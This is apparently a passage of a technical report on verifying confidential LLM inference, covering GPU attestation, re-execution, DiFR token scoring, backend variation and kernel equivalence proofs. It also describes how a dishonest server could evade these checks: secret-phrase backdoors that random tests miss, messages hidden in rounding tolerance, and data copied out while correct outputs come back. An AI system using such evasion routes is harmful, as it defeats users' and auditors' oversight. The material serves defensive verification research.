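The list doesn't include kernels from applications. NVIDIA creates its reference values when it builds the driver and the video BIOS, before it can know which kernels a customer will compile. A match with those values therefore can't confirm the kernels, even though "run-time states" might seem to include them. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that its attestation software reports, such as the driver version, whether the measurements match and whether debugging is on. None of these results identifies a loaded kernel or engine.

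In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user modified NVIDIA's Linux driver module, loaded it and found that GPU attestation still succeeded. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of its video BIOS, its fuses (permanent hardware settings) and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. The "driver" measurements therefore don't include the driver module, which runs on the CPU. The virtual machine's own measurements have to cover that module and the part of the driver that translates PTX into machine code.

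An unmeasured kernel may still be protected. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, the encrypted connection between the CPU and a confidential GPU also carries the kernels, so the owner of the host computer can't replace one on its way to the GPU. If the clinic trusts the software inside the virtual machine, it can also trust that the GPU received the kernels the software sent. GPU attestation supports this by showing that the other end of the connection is a genuine NVIDIA GPU in the right mode, but it doesn't identify the kernels that arrived.

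### Compiled code in current confidential inference systems

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a careful design that covers a lot but does not mention compiled kernels. CORDE lets an AI agent send a user's data to outside services only after recording exactly what it will send, to whom and why. Users can inspect these records, but can rely on them only if they know that the server runs the published software.

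CORDE serves the language model Qwen3-32B with vLLM on an H100, inside a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. The attestation covers the virtual machine's image, the hashes of the container images, their start-up commands and the folders they may mount. A program in the attested configuration checks the GPU, and vLLM starts only if the check succeeds. The weights arrive separately, and a loader checks them, the tokenizer and the configuration files against hashes stored in the attested container image before vLLM may load them.

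The paper doesn't discuss compiled kernels or their caches, but its description of the set-up allows some inferences:

| Item | Coverage in CORDE |
|---|---|
| Kernels that come ready-made in the container image | The hash of the image |
| Compilers and kernel source code in the image | The hash of the image |
| Weights, tokenizer and configuration files | Hashes in the image, which the loader checks |
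| Kernels that vLLM compiles after it starts | No hash of their own that the paper mentions |

For the kernels in the last row, a reviewer can probably rely on the compiler's inputs, much as the clinic could in the earlier example of a server with empty caches. The containers can't write to their main file system, and their temporary storage is in memory. If vLLM saves compiled kernels, it presumably puts them there, so they disappear when the server stops and the operator can't prepare them in advance. The operator also can't add a cache disk without changing the attested list of mounts. A reviewer should still confirm where vLLM keeps its caches and whether the image already contains some.

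Shiina and colleagues also turn on vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but the mode doesn't identify the kernels. To record kernel hashes as well, CORDE's developers would need something other than Intel's registers, since CORDE runs on AMD hardware.

ENCLAVEX comes closer to measuring code at run time. A module in the virtual machine's operating system hashes the running machine-learning application and signs the hash. A separate service checks the signed hash against the user's policy and releases the decryption keys only if it matches. Schambach and colleagues tested the system with a Llama model on an H200 and found no loss of speed compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine.

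The model in those tests ran as a TensorRT-LLM engine built for the H200, which a serving program loads as a separate file, so it matters whether the engine counts as part of the application. If the module hashes only the program and its libraries, an operator could replace the engine without changing the measurement, unless another check covers that file. If the hash includes the engine, the user's policy needs the right value for it, so the operator would have to build the engine beforehand and publish its hash. A policy that requires an exact match can't accept an engine newly compiled on the server.

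## Testing what a compiled model computes

An engine newly compiled on a server has no published hash, but a verifier can still check its outputs. The verifier runs the same inputs through a trusted copy of the model and accepts any artifact whose outputs agree closely enough, regardless of its bytes. How closely they should agree depends on how much of the server's hardware and software the verifier can reproduce.

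### Exact re-execution

If the verifier can copy all of it, the outputs should match bit for bit. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that works this way:

1. The customer signs a request that names the model, the hash of the software container, the GPU architecture, the driver version, the rules for choosing tokens and a seed for the random-number generator.
2. An operator runs the request in that environment and signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the output.
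3. The operator encrypts the request and output and publishes them with the receipt.
4. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the result. A group of verifiers then decrypts the record inside TEEs, repeats the calculation on the same GPU architecture and compares the bytes.
5. If at least two-thirds of the group find a match, the result stands. Otherwise the operator loses a deposit.

EigenAI requires the operator to use fixed CUDA and driver versions and turn off autotuning. Its own matrix kernels add partial sums in a fixed order, and the rest of the engine builds on llama.cpp, an open-source inference program.

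Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two H100 servers, for 10,000 runs in total. They hashed each prompt together with its output tokens and logits, which are the scores a model gives to the possible next tokens, and all the hashes matched. The outputs also matched when they varied the batch size by up to 20 percent or ran other work on the GPU. No hashes matched between an A100 and an H100, although the logits differed by only about 10⁻⁷. Because the hashes included the logits, the generated text may often have been the same.

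The deterministic kernels added about 1.8 percent to the total running time. The baseline was NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, so this figure doesn't show how EigenAI compares with a complete serving system such as vLLM.

A deposit can make rare checks sufficient. Suppose cheating on a request saves the operator an amount G, getting caught costs S, and the chance of a check is π. Cheating loses money on average if

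(1 − π)G < πS, or π > G / (G + S).

If G is $1 and S is $999, the verifiers need to check slightly more than one request in 1,000. But faulty memory can cause a mismatch without any fraud. It changed some outputs during testing until the team turned on error correction, and an honest operator with a similar fault could lose its deposit.

### Recomputing the output of an ordinary server

Exact checks may not require special kernels. Cankaya (2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*) repeated calculations on unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. The results were identical whenever the GPU model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs were the same. The only exception was a kernel for compressed weights that adds partial results in no fixed order.

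Of these conditions, only the batch size changes while a server runs, so the operator has to log one extra number for each pass through the model. The contents of the other requests in the batch never affected the result. These servers chose kernels by fixed rules, and an operator who tunes kernels by timing would presumably have to log the selected configurations too.

The auditor may not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on a CPU and predicts the exact bits that several NVIDIA GPUs, including the A100 and H100, produce for the small language model Qwen3 4B. It reproduces details such as how the A100 aligns products in a 26-bit window and truncates the bits that don't fit. For one exponential instruction, it uses a 4 GB table of the hardware's outputs for every 32-bit input. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes similar simulators that matched GPUs on 100,000 random 16 × 16 matrix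 multiplications, but leaves integrating them into a whole model for future work.

Cankaya argues that rounding errors can serve as a signature of the hardware and software that produced an output, but the signature isn't unique. Batch sizes of 4 and 5 sometimes gave the same bits, and for prompts above about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the results of processing the prompt.

A provider could also avoid floating-point rounding. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes an engine that gives the same logits on ARM and x86-64 processors. However, the provider would have to serve an integer version of the model, whose answers may differ from the original's.

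### When two correct kernels choose different tokens

A verifier who can't reproduce the exact conditions has to tolerate some rounding differences. Suppose a language model is choosing between two words and always takes the one with the higher logit:

| | Logit for "large" | Logit for "big" | Chosen word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 12.001 | 12.000 | "large" |
| Kernel A | 12.002 | 11.999 | "large" |
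| Kernel B | 11.999 | 12.001 | "big" |

Both kernels are correct to within 0.002, but they produce different words. With kernel A, the logit for "large" is the highest by 0.003. Kernel B shifts that gap by 0.005, which puts another word ahead by 0.002. More generally, if two kernels differ by at most ε on every logit, the chosen token can change only when the top two logits are within 2ε of each other.

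One changed token can alter everything after it, because the model chooses each token based on its earlier output. A verifier who generated a separate answer and compared the two texts might therefore reject an honest server. A better test is to feed the server's answer to the trusted model and check how reasonable the server's choice was at each position.

### Scoring each token with DiFR

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. Its main version, Token-DiFR, works as follows:

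1. The provider generates an answer with an agreed model, settings and random seed.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole answer to a trusted copy of the model. Since all the tokens are already known, the model can process them in parallel, often with three to five times the throughput of generating them.
3. The verifier recreates the provider's random choices. Many servers pick a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total, zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T gᵢ. Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature (a setting for how random the choices are) and gᵢ is noise that depends only on the seed.
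4. For each position, the verifier subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total. The score is 0 if both sides chose the same token.
5. The verifier caps very large scores, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

In the example above, the temperature is 0, so there is no noise. If the provider used kernel B and the verifier used kernel A, the score for "big" would be 12.002 − 11.999 = 0.003. If a faulty engine had returned a word with a logit of 8, the score would be about 4.

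To set the threshold, the verifier runs the approved model on trusted hardware and scores the results in the same way. These runs can include every type of GPU the verifier considers acceptable. The verifier might then choose a threshold that only 1 percent of honest batches exceed.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on A100 and H200 GPUs, generating up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts. They also tested deliberate changes, including quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. These results appear to come from tests in which the honest runs included both GPU types.

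The main numbers are the probability that a randomly chosen altered batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The numbers in brackets cover only thresholds that wrongly flag less than 1 percent of honest batches, and are scaled so that 0.5 again means guessing.

| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache of earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 (0.792) | 0.832 (0.537) |
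| 300 | 0.999 (0.977) | 0.922 (0.587) |
| 1,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.979 (0.718) |
| 3,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.998 (0.930) |
| 10,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) |

A verifier who wants few false alarms should therefore plan for about 1,000 tokens to detect 4-bit weights, and up to 10,000 to detect the 8-bit cache. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was harder to detect, and the main detection score was only 0.77 even with 10,000 tokens. When the provider and verifier used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough.

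The test needs so many tokens because most of them don't help distinguish an altered model from the original. Honest servers chose the same token as the verifier more than 98 percent of the time, and a slightly altered model often did so more than 95 percent of the time.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal values, which differ even when the tokens agree. It detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B from two tokens, scoring 0.9997 on the main measure. But the provider has to modify its server to record these values, and they show only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it.

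In November 2025, the researchers tried Token-DiFR on five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each at temperature 0. Groq's scores fell between those of the researchers' 16-bit reference and the same model with an 8-bit cache. SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit reference, which matched its advertised setup. The other three companies scored higher, but two of them used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the engine is faulty.

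A dishonest provider could also use the right model only for requests at temperature 0. To check other requests, the verifier must control the seed and know the provider's sampling method. Checking requests at any temperature also requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot audit most proprietary models.

### How much variation to tolerate

The DiFR experiments show how a wide tolerance can hide a real change. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest server running Hugging Face's software had an average score of 0.06, higher than the 0.05 for 4-bit weights under vLLM. A threshold on this average that accepted the honest server would also accept the 4-bit model. The averages leave out tokens that the verifier's sampling filters would have excluded. These tokens were almost five times as common with 4-bit weights, so a score that counted them might separate the two.

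Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B out of their main honest group because they considered the differences too large to accept as noise. With Llama 3.1 8B, the Hugging Face software produced almost no extra variation, so the verifier has to set the tolerance separately for each model.

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) measures how much the inference software, or backend, affects a model's test scores. It compares vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama with the Transformers library on one H100. The tests use five models and four benchmarks, with 16-bit weights, a batch size of one and no random sampling.

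The largest difference was 16.6 percentage points. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B answered 78.5 percent of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correctly with Transformers and 61.9 percent with Ollama. Most of this gap came from hidden settings, not rounding. Ollama added an extra token to the start of the prompt and penalised the model for repeating words. The researchers changed such settings one at a time:

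| Change | Benchmark | Effect on DeepSeek's score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Ollama's extra token | GSM8K | +7.35 points |
| Remove Ollama's repetition penalty | GSM8K | +11.67 points |
| Stop Ollama from reusing stored prompt calculations | GPQA | +3.54 points |
| Make the same change in llama.cpp | GPQA | −0.51 points |
| Change how LMDeploy breaks ties | GPQA | −3.54 points |

GPQA is a set of science questions. The version in the study has 198 questions, so 3.54 points is a net change of seven answers.

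Exact ties occur because 16-bit numbers have limited precision. Near 12, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so all the logits in the "large" and "big" example would round to 12. PyTorch then picks the token with the lower ID, while LMDeploy's choice depends on which GPU thread finishes first.

A verifier can compare the prompt tokens and sampling settings exactly and allow a tolerance only for numerical differences. It shouldn't tolerate the 16.6-point difference reported in this study. For most backends, the numerical differences were small. Before the texts diverged, the typical error in the top token's log-probability was below 0.01, or about 1 percent of its probability.

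Benchmark scores are also a poor way to check whether two engines agree, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Pape and colleagues found that the share of changed answers was consistently larger than the difference in accuracy.

Another option is to set a tolerance for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. *TAO* (2025) does this using theoretical limits on rounding error and measurements from representative inputs. It doesn't combine the limits across the whole model, because this is impractical for deep networks. Checking each operation can be much stricter than testing only the final output, but the verifier needs the intermediate values.

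### Proving that two kernels compute the same function

Tests cover only the inputs somebody tries. Several recent tools run a kernel on symbols instead of numbers, so that each output becomes a formula. They check whether this formula always equals the one from a trusted reference kernel. For example, (x + y)² and x² + 2xy + y² are equal for all real numbers, although a computer may round them differently.

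*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) introduced Volta, a tool that reads PTX. Volta proved the equivalence of kernels for matrix multiplication, convolution and attention in less than three minutes per proof step. The examples included a 64 × 64 block of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix product, and attention with 16 queries and 512 keys. Volta requires fixed input sizes and rejects kernels whose memory addresses or branches depend on the data.

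Vu and Tan (2026), in *RACER*, extended this approach to 2,408 kernels from widely used libraries. Their tool proved that 70.5 percent of them were equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration, and found no signs of a bug in their other configurations. It couldn't analyse 20.7 percent of the kernels. Each proof covers only the tensor sizes and launch settings that the researchers checked.

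They also found 82 bugs, and estimated that a conventional output test would miss 35 of them even if it tried every possible input. One kernel added a small constant where it should have subtracted it, and the resulting error was small enough to be mistaken for rounding error.

Other bugs are large but appear only with unusual inputs. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, examined 6,988 AI-written GPU programs that had passed a standard output test and found that 600 were wrong. One program was supposed to add 64 numbers but added only half. With the test's random inputs, both the correct and incorrect sums were strongly negative, and the next step turned both into almost zero. In 400,000 sampled outputs, the error never exceeded 0.0005, below the tolerance of 0.01.

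All three tools treat floating-point numbers as exact real numbers. This lets them accept a kernel that adds the same numbers in a different order, but their proofs don't bound the rounding error. Two kernels could both pass and still lead the model to output different words when the top candidates are nearly tied. *RESOLVE* (2026) tracks which floating-point values approximate which real ones, but leaves bounds on numerical error for future work.

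A stricter method keeps the floating-point operations as they are. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) does this for simple kernels and treats the exponential as an unknown function. It proved one such kernel equivalent to its PyTorch reference. The proof failed for another kernel, in which an AI model had used a faster, approximate exponential, and the AI model then went back to the standard version.

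In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), Yang, Deng and colleagues developed a checker that can prove that two compiled kernels return identical bits. They built it into Triton's autotuner, which can then restrict its search to kernels with the same output bits. With this restriction, timing noise can still change which kernel the autotuner selects, but it doesn't change the output. The checker is conservative and sometimes treats matching kernels for sums and normalization as different. The autotuner can still vary settings that don't affect the order of the additions, such as how far ahead a kernel loads its data.

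These proofs cover PTX, which ptxas or the driver must still translate into the machine code that an NVIDIA GPU runs. They don't cover that translation, and Lebar's fuzzer found many errors in ptxas. If a TensorRT engine contains only finished cubins, there is no PTX for the tools to check. So for now, the tools are more useful for approving kernels before compilation than for examining an unfamiliar engine.

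### What matching outputs can miss

Output tests can catch faults in artifacts whose hashes are correct. In the XLA incident at Anthropic, the source and compiler were genuine but token selection was wrong. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar fault by making the server choose randomly between the two most likely tokens 1 percent of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score didn't reveal the fault, but a score that counted only the rarest, largest deviations perfectly separated faulty batches from fault-free ones with 10,000 tokens.

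Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If a fault affects a fraction f of requests, the chance that n random checks include at least one affected request is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a fault affects one request in 100,000, 1,000 checks have about a 1 percent chance of finding it, and the verifier would need about 300,000 for a 95 percent chance. Random tests would almost certainly never trigger a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. Checking a random sample of real requests is better, because the server can't tell in advance which ones the verifier will choose. However, the sample still has to include the request with the phrase.

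Output tests also do not detect what else the program does, such as copying a clinic's scans to a third party while returning the correct diagnosis. EigenAI's re-execution has the same limitation. The operator runs the model before encrypting the record, so the operator's software must handle prompts in readable form unless something else protects them, although EigenAI's designers list the operator as having no access to unencrypted prompts.

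Proofs can reveal some side effects on the GPU. Vu and Tan found a kernel that wrote 4,096 values when the output had room for only 64. The 64 values were correct, so an ordinary test would pass, but the other 4,032 overwrote neighbouring memory. Their tool detected this because it tracks every write. Biberstein and colleagues' tool deliberately ignores such effects. None of these proofs covers code an engine runs on the CPU.

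A tolerance can help a dishonest server leak data. Cankaya points out that the server could hide a message in small choices that the verifier accepts as noise. If it could choose freely between two tokens at 2 percent of positions, a 1,000-token answer could carry about 20 hidden bits. Exact re-execution with a fixed seed closes this channel, but it wouldn't detect a copy of the scans sent over a separate network connection.
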